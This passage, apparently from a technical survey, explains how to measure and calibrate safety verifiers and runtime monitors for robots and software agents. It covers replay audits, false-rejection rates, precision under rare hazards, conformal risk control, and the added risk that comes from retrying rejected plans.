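A replay is informative only if the restored state matches the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test for this in an environment for software agents. The test restores each saved state five times and compares digital fingerprints of the copies. All 144 checks passed, and the test also detected all 45 errors that the experimenters planted. But comparing copies can't reveal what the snapshot never saved, since every copy will lack it.

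The measured error rates also depend on how hazards are labelled. In the WAtcher trials, fixed rules labelled the replays, and people did not audit those labels. Two annotators did check 300 random examples from the training and test data, and agreed with the automatic labels on 95.7% of them. That is reassuring when hazards are common, but less so when they make up 1.8% of proposals. If the rules mislabelled 1% of the safe chunks in the larger run, they would produce about 98 false hazards, more than half of the 178 hazards labelled.

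Replaying one chunk at a time can also miss delayed effects. In the larger run, 39 trials still had a hazard with Safe-Guard on. In 22 of them, Safe-Guard had accepted a chunk that caused the hazard directly. In another 12, an accepted chunk had set up a hazard that happened after the chunk ended, such as an object falling from a poor position. The error rates count such a chunk as a correct acceptance. Two more hazards began during a retreat or a stop, and three remained unexplained.

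### Comparing the verifier with random rejection

A verifier with no skill can still reduce accidents, because every rejection makes the arm retreat, which avoids some hazards even if the verifier rejects the wrong chunks. Shan and colleagues therefore added a control that rejected each chunk at random with a probability of 5.4%, the same share that Safe-Guard rejected. They also tested a perfect detector, which used replays to reject exactly the hazardous chunks. The table combines the results for the 160 trials.

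| Rule | Trials with a hazard | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 39 | 132 |
| Random rejection | 35 | 130 |
| Safe-Guard | 13 | 137 |
| Perfect detector | 5 | 140 |

Safe-Guard prevented 26 hazardous trials, while rejecting chunks at random prevented four, few enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of Safe-Guard's benefit therefore came from choosing the right chunks to reject, which was not true of the pricing system in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT*.

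Even with the perfect detector, five hazards remained. All five started after an accepted chunk had ended, so scoring the chunk more accurately could not have prevented them.

### The price of each avoided hazard

Shan and colleagues also varied the threshold. A lower threshold rejects more chunks, which prevents more hazards but makes the arm spend longer retreating. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.40, for instance, adds 0.8 seconds of retreat per trial and prevents a hazard in 4.4% of trials. This works out to $0.8/0.044$, or about 18 seconds of extra retreat for each hazardous trial avoided.

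| Threshold | Chunks rejected | Hazardous trials | Retreat time per trial | Extra retreat per hazardous trial avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0% | 24.4% | 0 s | |
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 1.0 s | 8 s |
| 0.40 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.8 s | 18 s |
| 0.30 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.2 s | 56 s |

The robot loses more time per hazardous trial avoided as the threshold falls, because the highest-scoring chunks are rejected first and each further reduction rejects chunks that are more likely to be safe. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 is worthwhile only if a hazardous trial is worse than losing 56 seconds of the robot's time, which is probably true of a broken mug but probably not of a grazing touch.

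Going from no verifier to a threshold of 0.30 adds an average of 17 seconds per hazardous trial avoided. The last step alone adds three times that much per trial avoided, so it would be a mistake to judge that step by the average.

These estimates are rough, since the last step is based on a drop from 13 hazardous trials to 9. They also exclude the time spent on checking, which is about 0.8 seconds per trial at any threshold (32 milliseconds per chunk, with 24 chunks per trial).

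### Why most rejections are false

Only 22% of Safe-Guard's rejections in the larger run were correct, even though it caught 82% of hazards and rejected only 5.3% of safe chunks. This is because hazards are rare, just as mistakes became rarer for the shop verifier when the agent improved. Out of 1,000 chunks, about 18 are hazardous, and Safe-Guard rejects 15 of them. It also rejects 52 of the 982 safe chunks, so 15 of its 67 rejections are correct.

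This is Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that are hazardous, $s$ the share of hazardous proposals that the verifier rejects, and $f$ its false-rejection rate. The share of rejections that are correct, called precision, is

$$P(\text{hazardous} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.018 \times 0.82}{0.018 \times 0.82 + 0.982 \times 0.053} \approx 0.22.$$

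For half of the rejections to be correct at the same detection rate, Safe-Guard would need a false-rejection rate of 1.5%.

This problem often doesn't show up in test sets because their designers include plenty of hazards. Shan and colleagues tested a retrained version of Safe-Guard on 1,352 new chunks, 45% of them hazardous. It rejected 567 hazardous chunks and 60 safe ones, a precision of 90%. When the same version checked the model's own proposals during simulated tasks, its precision was 20.5%. Safe-Guard also caught a smaller share of hazards in those tasks, 79% instead of 92.5%, but this explains little of the drop, because even with the test set's error rates, precision would have been only 17% at a hazard rate of 1.8%.

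The effect can be much stronger for software agents. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on agents but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 100 were an attack, only about 2% of the flags would be correct.

Precision is also a poor way to compare verifiers when hazards are rare. In the larger run, a monitor modelled on an earlier system, ContactGuard, rejected about as many chunks as Safe-Guard and had almost as high a precision (19.8%), but it caught only 70% of the hazards.

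Low precision can be acceptable. Safe-Guard retreats for about 6 seconds in total for each hazardous chunk it rejects, which may be worthwhile. The same precision would be dangerous in the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, because pilots might respond to frequent false alarms by switching it off.

### When the fallback is simply better

A rejection can be right even if the proposal is harmless, because the fallback may do the job better. In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) built a controller that takes advice from a planner only when the planner's model of the world seems reliable, and otherwise uses its base controller alone. On Pendulum, a standard task of swinging a pendulum upright, it abstained from using the planner in all ten runs, which had different random seeds.

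Development tests suggest that abstaining was right. A version that forced the controller to follow the planner's advice scored 54 points lower than the fallback in the normal task (−1,332 against −1,278), and 34 points lower with a longer and heavier pendulum. A weaker version of the planner changed nothing.

Ten out of ten is weak evidence, though, because a fixed rule turned the planner off in any task with more than two possible actions, and Pendulum had five. The system never trained the planner's model in those runs, so there were no prediction errors to use in judging its reliability. The result amounts to one decision repeated ten times, and Zhang and colleagues chose the rule after seeing only two tasks.

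Acceptances can be just as uninformative, as in their other task, balancing a pole on a cart. The reliability check accepted the planner's advice in seven of ten runs, but a further check allowed the advice only when it matched the action the controller already preferred. Accepting the advice therefore never changed what the controller did in the tests.

### A rejection rate without a replay

In *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes driving rules when a simulated car meets a situation its stored rules don't cover. The verifier predicts the next few steps with a learned traffic model and accepts a rule only if all its safety conditions hold at every step. Over 1,000 highway episodes, it rejected 18.0% of roughly 39,000 proposals, and another 2.1% were badly formed. The total number of proposals is inferred from how often the system called the language model.

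An 18% rejection rate could mean that the language model makes many bad proposals or that the verifier is too strict. If every accepted proposal was sound, the false-rejection rate could be anything from zero to about 18%. Cui and colleagues say that the verifier errs towards rejection, so mistakes in the traffic model should mostly reduce availability, not safety. They also audited the 57 distinct new rules that the system accepted and judged 54 of them consistent with driving guidelines. But an audit of accepted rules can only find false acceptances. To find false rejections, someone would have to run a sample of the roughly 7,000 rejected proposals from the same traffic situations.

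### Measuring on a physical robot

A team can run matched scenarios on a physical robot, since it can't restore the robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes running the same scenarios with and without a monitor to separate the accidents the monitor prevents from its unnecessary interventions.

Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on a real arm in 60 layouts with a staged hazard, such as a bottle in the arm's path, and 60 without one. In the hazardous layouts, Safe-Guard cut accidents from 43 to 6 and raised completed tasks from 18 to 44. It made at least one false rejection in 3 of the 60 safe layouts. This 5% isn't comparable with the 5.3% from simulation, because each layout involves many chunks.

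*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for such comparisons: safety gain (the harm the monitor prevents), residual hazard (the harm that remains) and availability cost (the performance the system loses). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies them to a vision system for landing aircraft, which made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Adding monitors increased both safety gain and availability cost, so reporting only safety gain would make every extra monitor look worthwhile.

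### What a report should contain

A report on a system with a verifier should give these figures:

1. The number of proposals, rejections and separate trials, so that readers can see how far repeated proposals inflate the counts.
2. The share of proposals that are unsafe in normal operation, with the exact rule for calling one unsafe.
3. The number of rejected and accepted actions that the team replayed, how it chose them, and how many were unsafe.
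4. Both error rates, with confidence intervals. A guarantee on one does not cover the other. Römer, Kobras and colleagues, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, can bound false alarms but not missed failures, because they calibrate only on successful runs.
5. The number of saved states that the team tried to restore, including attempts that failed.
6. Results for the same scenarios with no verifier, with the verifier, and with random rejection at the same rate.
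7. The time and task success lost to rejections, and any harm that the fallback caused.
8. The extra cost per accident avoided at several thresholds.
9. The false-rejection rate in use, next to the intended one. In *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates robot alarms by restoring saved states, one monitor with a 5% target raised false alarms 26.5% of the time.
10. How early the verifier acts. Römer and colleagues note that a monitor can score well on accuracy by waiting until the end of a task, when its warning is useless. Another monitor in *RESCUE* had a false-alarm rate of just 2.3%, yet acting on its alarms still had a net cost.
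11. Both error rates on tasks that were absent from the training data. On four such tasks, the retrained Safe-Guard caught 61.5% of hazardous chunks, down from 79%, and rejected 6.9% of safe ones, up from 5.8%.

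## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

Replaying saved states shows which error rates a given threshold produces. With conformal calibration, the designer instead chooses an error rate and uses held-out examples to set the threshold. Unlike Chow's rule, this method doesn't require accurate probabilities or a penalty for each mistake. It does require new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out examples, meaning that every order of the combined cases is equally likely.

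### A small worked example

Suppose a household robot uses a language model to choose its next step from a short list, and the model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. The designer has nine past instructions and knows the right step for each. The calibration score for an instruction is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right step, so a high score means that the model did badly. In order, the nine scores are

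$$0.05,\ 0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.55,\ 0.75,\ 0.90.$$

The designer will tolerate an error rate $\epsilon$ of 20%. With $N$ examples, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8,$$

which is 0.75. For each new instruction, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

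Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one and 0.15 to everything else. Both bowls remain as options, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the model had given 0.85 to the plastic bowl, only that option would have remained and the robot would have acted.

The robot drops the right option only if the new instruction's score is above 0.75. Because the ten instructions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It exceeds the eighth-lowest of the other nine only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens with 20% probability. This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A poor model has higher calibration scores, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions, but it still keeps the right option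 at least 80% of the time.

Nine examples are too few to guarantee an error rate of 5%, which requires at least 19. The cut-off would have to be the tenth-lowest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine examples that the designer might have collected. The designer has a 7% chance of collecting a set whose cut-off keeps the right option less than 60% of the time.

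### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this rule for robots directed by language models, in a system called KnowNo. The model generates four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The program then gives the model a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and uses the model's probabilities for the letters A to E as confidences. The probability of a whole written step would be a poor measure of confidence because it depends heavily on the length of the text.

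When the robot asks for help, a person picks the right option from those that remain, or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the right option is missing, so an 85% chance of keeping that option gives an 85% chance of completing the task.

The 85% covers all instructions, including those the robot asked about. If the robot asks about half of them and fails on 15% overall, it could fail on up to 30% of those it handles alone. Selective risk can therefore be well above the stated error rate.

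To guard against an unlucky calibration set, Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and calibrate more strictly than the target requires, which makes them 99% sure of reaching it. For a target of 85%, they calibrate for about 89%.

Tasks with several steps need a different calculation because each step changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Calibrating each step separately would also let errors accumulate over the task.

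KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one example. Its confidence in a task is its lowest confidence in the right option at any step, so a task with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.35 gets 0.35. The designer finds the cut-off from these task confidences, and the robot applies it at every step. The robot keeps the right option at every step exactly when the lowest confidence is above the cut-off, so the guarantee covers the entire task. Longer tasks have more chances of a low confidence, which lowers the cut-off, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

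In simulated and physical manipulation tasks, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. The guarantee doesn't cover this reduction. KnowNo keeps the fewest options possible, on average, only if the model's confidences are true probabilities.

### Asking better questions

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) keep KnowNo's calibration but change how the model arrives at its confidences. Before deployment, they give the model 400 tasks with the right options and have it explain in writing why those options are right. When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the three most similar tasks with their explanations, and the model uses them to reason about the instruction before it rates the options. The method doesn't require retraining the model.

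In their illustration, the cut-off is 0.85, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.15. Better reasoning should give the right option more confidence and the others less, so the designer can raise the minimum confidence and the robot has fewer options to ask about. Liang and colleagues report fewer unnecessary questions for the same guaranteed success rate. They calibrate on a separate set of 400 tasks. Reusing the explained tasks would probably make the model look better than it is, since it could retrieve the answers.

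Liang and colleagues also point out that success and help rates miss some mistakes. A robot asked for a soda might offer a choice of Coke, Sprite or an apple. It has asked for help and its list contains the right answer, but the question is a bad one because an apple isn't a soda. A low help rate isn't necessarily good, because some instructions are ambiguous. The researchers therefore measure an overask rate, the share of clear tasks on which the robot is unsure, and an overstep rate, the share of its confident choices that are wrong. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't limit the overstep rate, which is the selective risk of acting without help.

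### Limiting bad choices when there is a fallback

Many planners choose among routes or speeds, where several answers may be acceptable and some mistakes are worse than others. Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the standard rule. If a larger safety margin $\lambda$ never increases the loss, the designer picks the smallest margin for which

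$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration example $i$ and $\alpha$ is the limit. The expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 100 examples and a limit of 5%, the average loss on the examples must be at most 4.05%. With a limit of 2%, it must be at most 1.02%, so a small calibration set is much more expensive when the limit is strict.

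Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, applied the method to simulations of two robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1, with weakened motors, extra loads and slippery feet. Each impaired robot makes two fairly safe test runs, from which a model predicts how it would handle stairs, boxes and slopes. Each mission offers three routes, with declining as the fallback. A route counts as feasible if its measured chance of success is at least 70%. A robot's loss is the share of all its missions on which the planner picks an infeasible route, so declining adds nothing to the loss.

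The planner takes the fastest route whose predicted chance of success is at least 70% plus the margin. Suppose it predicts 78% for a short route and 95% for a detour. With a margin of 5 points it takes the short route, and with a margin of 10 points it takes the detour. If only the short route turns out to be feasible, the larger margin leads to a worse choice. The loss can therefore rise as the margin grows, so the standard rule's guarantee no longer holds.

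Iqbal and Kumar fix this by replacing each robot's loss at a given margin with the highest loss at that margin or any larger one. This upper envelope never rises as the margin grows, and it is never below the real loss. For one robot it might look like this:

| Margin | 0 | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Always decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 8% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Upper envelope | 8% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

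They apply the standard rule to the envelopes of 100 calibration robots. For a new robot $r^*$ and the chosen margin $\hat\lambda$, this gives

$$E[L_{r^*}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha,$$

provided that the robots are exchangeable, the mission mix stays the same and the model was complete before calibration began. The price is some unnecessary caution. The example robot loses only 3% at a margin of 5 points, but the calibration treats it as losing 6%.

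The next table shows the share of missions that two kinds of planner declined, averaged over 20 splits of the data. The outcome planner predicts the robot's success on each terrain and can switch routes as the margin grows. The policy planner learns which route to prefer and can only take that route or decline.

| Limit on infeasible choices | Go2, outcome | Go2, policy | H1, outcome | H1, policy |
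|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 4.4% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 22.3% | 32.4% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 31.8% | 36.4% | 56.6% |
| 2% | 11.7% | 60.7% | 59.9% | 81.8% |

Under the same 5% limit, the policy planner declined about four times as many Go2 missions as the outcome planner, so how many missions a guarantee rules out depends heavily on whether the system can try another option before it declines. Penalising infeasible routes during training closed much of the gap, but the best penalty differed for each limit. For the H1, even the better planner declined more than half of its missions at the 2% limit.

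The limit covers only the choice of route, so it doesn't apply to falls. It is also a percentage of all missions, including declined ones. At the 5% limit, the H1 policy planner chose infeasible routes on 4.5% of all missions but attempted only 43.4% of missions, so about 10% of the routes it attempted were infeasible. The outcome planner's rate was about 6%.

### Limiting the risk of committed actions alone

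A designer who wants to limit selective risk has the same problem, because the risk can rise when the threshold gets stricter. If a verifier accepts ten actions and one is unsafe, the risk is 10%. A stricter threshold that removes only one safe action raises it to 11%.

Angelopoulos deals with this by measuring how far the chosen threshold moves when someone removes a single calibration example. Let $K$ be the largest such move, counted in places when the examples are in order of confidence. If the threshold is the lowest one that keeps the measured error rate among accepted examples to $\alpha$, then

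$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

Suppose $K$ is 5 on average. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 4\%$, the last term is just under 1%, so the guaranteed error rate is about 5%. With 100 examples, the last term is 9.5%, and the guarantee is too weak to be much use. $K$ tends to be small when the confidence score ranks cases well. The designer can estimate $K$ by resampling the calibration data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

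Other recent results apply when the designer chooses the threshold from a fixed list of candidates. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the excess risk from searching the list grows only with the logarithm of its length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a single certificate that covers both the risk among accepted cases and the share of cases accepted, even when the designer uses the data to choose among thresholds.

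### Choosing the best of several candidates

Many robot policies now generate several candidate actions and execute the one that a verifier scores highest. This breaks a guarantee calibrated on single candidates. As with repeated proposals to the shop verifier, each extra candidate is another chance to accept something unsafe. Choosing the highest score also tends to select the candidate the verifier is most wrong about, so the selected candidate isn't exchangeable with the candidates used for calibration.

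*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), short for "best of K bad options", calibrates on whole decisions instead. Each calibration example includes the scene, all the candidates, the selected action and whether that action proved unsafe. A new decision goes through the same selection, so its selected action is exchangeable with the earlier ones. For the same reason, the designer of a planner that keeps replanning until a plan passes should calibrate on the plans that finally pass, with the same limit on attempts as in deployment.

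BOKBO's safety score comes from a small neural network that takes the camera images, the robot's position, the proposed action and the task as input, and predicts whether the selected action will press too hard on something. The robot executes the action if the predicted danger is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Singh and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of calibration decisions that are both executed and unsafe stays below the limit, with a small correction for sample size.

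They tested this in simulation on ten tasks of picking up groceries, with a limit of 5%. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile over repeated random splits of the data.

| Rule | Unsafe share of executed actions | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always execute the best candidate | 8.6% | | 100% |
| Ordinary threshold from held-out data | 3.4% | 2.0–14.3% | 79% |
| BOKBO, one threshold | 3.1% | 1.8–6.1% | 80% |
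| BOKBO, one threshold per task | 3.4% | 2.2–5.8% | 74% |
| Perfect detector | 0% | | 91% |

BOKBO was barely safer than an ordinary threshold in a typical split, but it avoided the bad splits. Singh and colleagues say that it achieves 87% of the possible safety improvement, but a fall from 8.6% to 3.1% is a reduction of only 64%. They also report that task success rose from 68% to 71%. Abstaining only removes attempts, so the success rate could not have risen if declined tasks were counted as failures.

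Singh and colleagues' calibrated threshold limits unsafe executed actions to 5% of all decisions, which is weaker than their claim that at most 5% of executed actions will be unsafe. When the system acts on 78% of decisions, the limit allows up to 6.4% of executed actions to be unsafe. In a smaller test with that coverage, the unsafe share of executed actions stayed within 5% in 86% of the splits.

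The difference matters most when the score is poor. If the score is unrelated to danger, 8.6% of executed actions will be unsafe at any threshold. The calibration can still meet its limit by executing only 58% of decisions, since 8.6% of 58% is 5%, but the executed actions are as dangerous as before.

Singh and colleagues tested two scores that need no extra computation, the policy's own confidence and the amount of disagreement among candidates. Both were almost uncorrelated with safety violations. They had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of random noise added to create the candidates, so they mostly measured that noise. With these scores, the unsafe share of executed actions stayed within 5% in only 15% and 12% of splits. Both scores were somewhat informative about safety when the candidates varied because of the policy's own randomness.

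A guarantee also depends on what counts as unsafe. Under a single force limit of 50 newtons, 45% of actions were violations, but expert demonstrations also exceeded that limit in 92% of the butter tasks. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a separate limit for each task, based on the forces in the demonstrations, and the violation rate fell to 8.6%.

### When the average hides the danger

A 5% error rate over ten equally common tasks could mean 5% on each, or 50% on one and none on the rest. With one threshold for all tasks, BOKBO kept the unsafe share within 5% in 71% of splits on the ketchup task, compared with 93% on the median task. Calibrating each task separately raised the lowest figure for any task to 93%, but it lowered coverage by six percentage points and required at least 19 calibration decisions per task. Nobody can calibrate separately for every possible situation, because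 a robot may meet each one only once.

Results can also exceed the limit by chance. In one of Iqbal and Kumar's splits, the H1 outcome planner chose infeasible routes on 5.7% of missions under a 5% limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change after calibration. When Singh and colleagues added slightly more noise to the candidates than any calibration example had, the typical unsafe share rose to 8.7%, and the robot executed more often than before. A safety predictor trained for one robot policy and used with another stayed within the limit in only 42% of splits. Iqbal and Kumar add a guard that declines missions when a robot's test runs look unfamiliar. The guarantee doesn't cover robots with damage worse than any in the calibration data, but results on 80 such robots were encouraging. The outcome planner declined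 47% of missions and chose infeasible routes on 3.5%.

A controller can also cause the change itself, because its threshold determines which actions run, and those actions determine which situations come next. If a designer collects examples under a strict threshold and then loosens it, the robot may reach situations that none of the examples cover. KnowNo avoids this problem only because every calibration task follows the right steps and a person who always answers correctly keeps the robot on those steps.

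### Adjusting caution during operation

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop exchangeability altogether and adjust the system's caution as results come in. Let $\lambda_t$ be how boldly the system acts at time $t$, $\ell_t$ the loss it then observes, between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ the target. The update is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\epsilon - \ell_t),$$

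where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and $\eta = 0.1$, a loss of 1 lowers $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a step without loss raises it by 0.005. The system therefore needs 19 good steps to regain the boldness it loses after one bad step.

The main assumption is that the system is eventually safe. There must be some level $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ such that, if the system stays at or below it for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is within the target. Provided that $\lambda$ doesn't start too low, the average loss up to time $t$ is then at most

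$$\epsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

This holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses in response to the system's actions. If $\lambda$ starts 1 above the safe level, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $K$ is 5, the bound is 20% after 100 steps and 6.5% after 1,000.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy campus junction, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The controller adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, aiming for an average distance of at least 2 m. At the three faster rates of adjustment, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the slowest rate, it collided because the controller didn't react quickly enough when people came near. A planner that calibrated prediction sets around the pedestrians took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every setting. It often stopped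 because of a wrong prediction about someone far away, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it.

All these results come from one scene. Even in the successful runs, the robot came within about 1.1 to 1.3 m of someone, because the 2 m target applied only to the average. The method suits losses that the system can observe and recover from, such as failed grasps on a conveyor belt. In a simulation of that task, it adjusted the belt speed and kept failures to 5%. It works poorly for irreversible actions, because it becomes more cautious only after harm occurs.

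### Stopping when the training data run out

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, try to stop a system before it makes a mistake. Their learner imitates an expert and may face different dynamics after training, like a car that learned on dry roads and now has to drive on snow. It has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the old environment, but only the expert's states in the new one, like dashcam footage without the steering commands.

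Many policies may match everything the expert did in the old environment yet disagree with each other elsewhere. The method picks one of them to act and a few others as validators. The system stops as soon as any validator would take a different action. The aim is to stop before the acting policy departs from what the expert would have done.

A few validators are enough because of a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies. On any recorded trajectory, the challenger disagrees with the acting policy before any validator does at most 5% of the time. Goel and colleagues use game theory to turn this into a way of choosing validators that works on average against every policy in the collection, including the unknown expert.

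For deterministic policies, they bound both the share of runs that the system stops in the old environment and its regret in the new one. Regret here is the extra cost compared with the expert up to the moment of stopping. With $n$ recordings from each environment and $|\Pi|$ possible policies, both bounds shrink roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

with regret measured as a share of the maximum cost of a run. Four times as much data halves them, and longer tasks need no extra data unless they raise the maximum cost or the number of possible policies. The constants are large, however. With a million possible policies and 95% confidence, about 58,000 recordings from each environment guarantee that the system stops in at most 7% of runs in the old environment, and that its regret in the new one is at most 28% of the maximum cost.

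The main theorem doesn't limit how often the system stops in the new environment. If the two environments have nothing in common, it may have to stop immediately. Even if regret is low before the system stops, stopping could leave the car in a dangerous position. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over, and bound the regret over the whole run. This bound accounts for damage that the expert can't repair, but it requires an expert ready to take control.

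### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether an agent can learn from scratch when one mistake may be final, and still ask for help less and less often. The agent can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances over $T$ steps is the overall chance of avoiding it. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

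Their first result is negative. In the worst case, as the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, its regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent infer the right action in the next. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

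Success becomes possible under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of policies simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The other is local generalisation: if the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar situation, the added danger is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever the action it is about to take has no close precedent among the mentor's answers. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

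$$\text{regret} \lesssim T^{-1/(2n+1)}, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

Regret and the share of steps with a question both go to zero, but very slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. Over a million steps, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions for $n = 1$, and a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions for $n = 10$. A robot with a camera would need a much more compact description of its surroundings for these bounds to help.

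*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions can permanently close off some states. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward per step relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The agent never gets a reset, and it may never see the same state twice.

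Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. The agent either commits to an existing policy, which may earn up to 1 or lose any amount, or abstains and gets 0. It sees the policy's reward only when it commits. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy does well in familiar situations and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent that explores only situations close to familiar ones can bring its average regret to zero. An agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret, because extremely unfamiliar situations may be common enough to make the average loss unlimited. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent cannot safely find out whether committing would be better than abstaining, and they conclude that it should always abstain.

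## What to do after a rejection

When a verifier rejects a plan, most planners can produce another. The system then has to try again, ask for help or give up. Trying again usually takes the fewest resources, but it weakens a risk limit that the designer set for single proposals.

### How retries change the risk

Suppose 30% of a planner's proposals are unsafe, and the verifier accepts 5% of the unsafe ones and rejects 10% of the safe ones. Each attempt then has a $0.7\times 0.9 = 63\%$ chance of producing a safe proposal that the verifier accepts, and a $0.3\times 0.05 = 1.5\%$ chance of producing an unsafe one that it accepts. If the system abstains after one rejection, its coverage is 64.5% and it acts unsafely in 1.5% of decisions.

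If the system instead retries until a plan passes, every decision ends in a commitment, and $1.5/64.5 = 2.3\%$ of decisions are unsafe. This is the selective risk of a single attempt, now applied to every decision. Retrying looks worthwhile because the system needs only 1.55 proposals per decision on average.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula, for language models that generate several answers and submit one that passes a check. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are safe, $\tau$ the share of safe ones that the verifier accepts, and $f$ its false acceptance rate. With $a = \tau p$ and $s = a + f(1-p)$, the probability of committing a safe action within $N$ attempts is

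$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

More attempts bring this closer to $a/s$, which is 97.7% here, but never above it. Only a better proposer or verifier can raise that limit.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and some tasks have no safe solution that the planner can find. The verifier should reject every proposal for such a task, but if it has a 5% chance of accepting each one, at least one of 20 independent tries passes with probability $1-0.95^{20} = 64\%$. Without a limit on retries, the system will eventually take an unsafe action.

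Real workloads mix the two cases. Suppose that on nine tasks in ten, 22% of proposals are unsafe, and on the tenth, every proposal is unsafe. Overall, 30% of proposals are still unsafe, so a test with one attempt per task gives the same results as before, and the difference appears only with retries.

| Attempts allowed | Coverage, equal tasks | Unsafe, equal tasks | Coverage, one in ten impossible | Unsafe, one in ten impossible |
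|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 1.5% | 64.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 2.2% | 89.3% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 2.3% | 96.4% | 7.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 11.4% |

On the mixed workload, raising the limit from 3 to 20 adds 7 percentage points of coverage, but about 70% of the extra commitments are unsafe.

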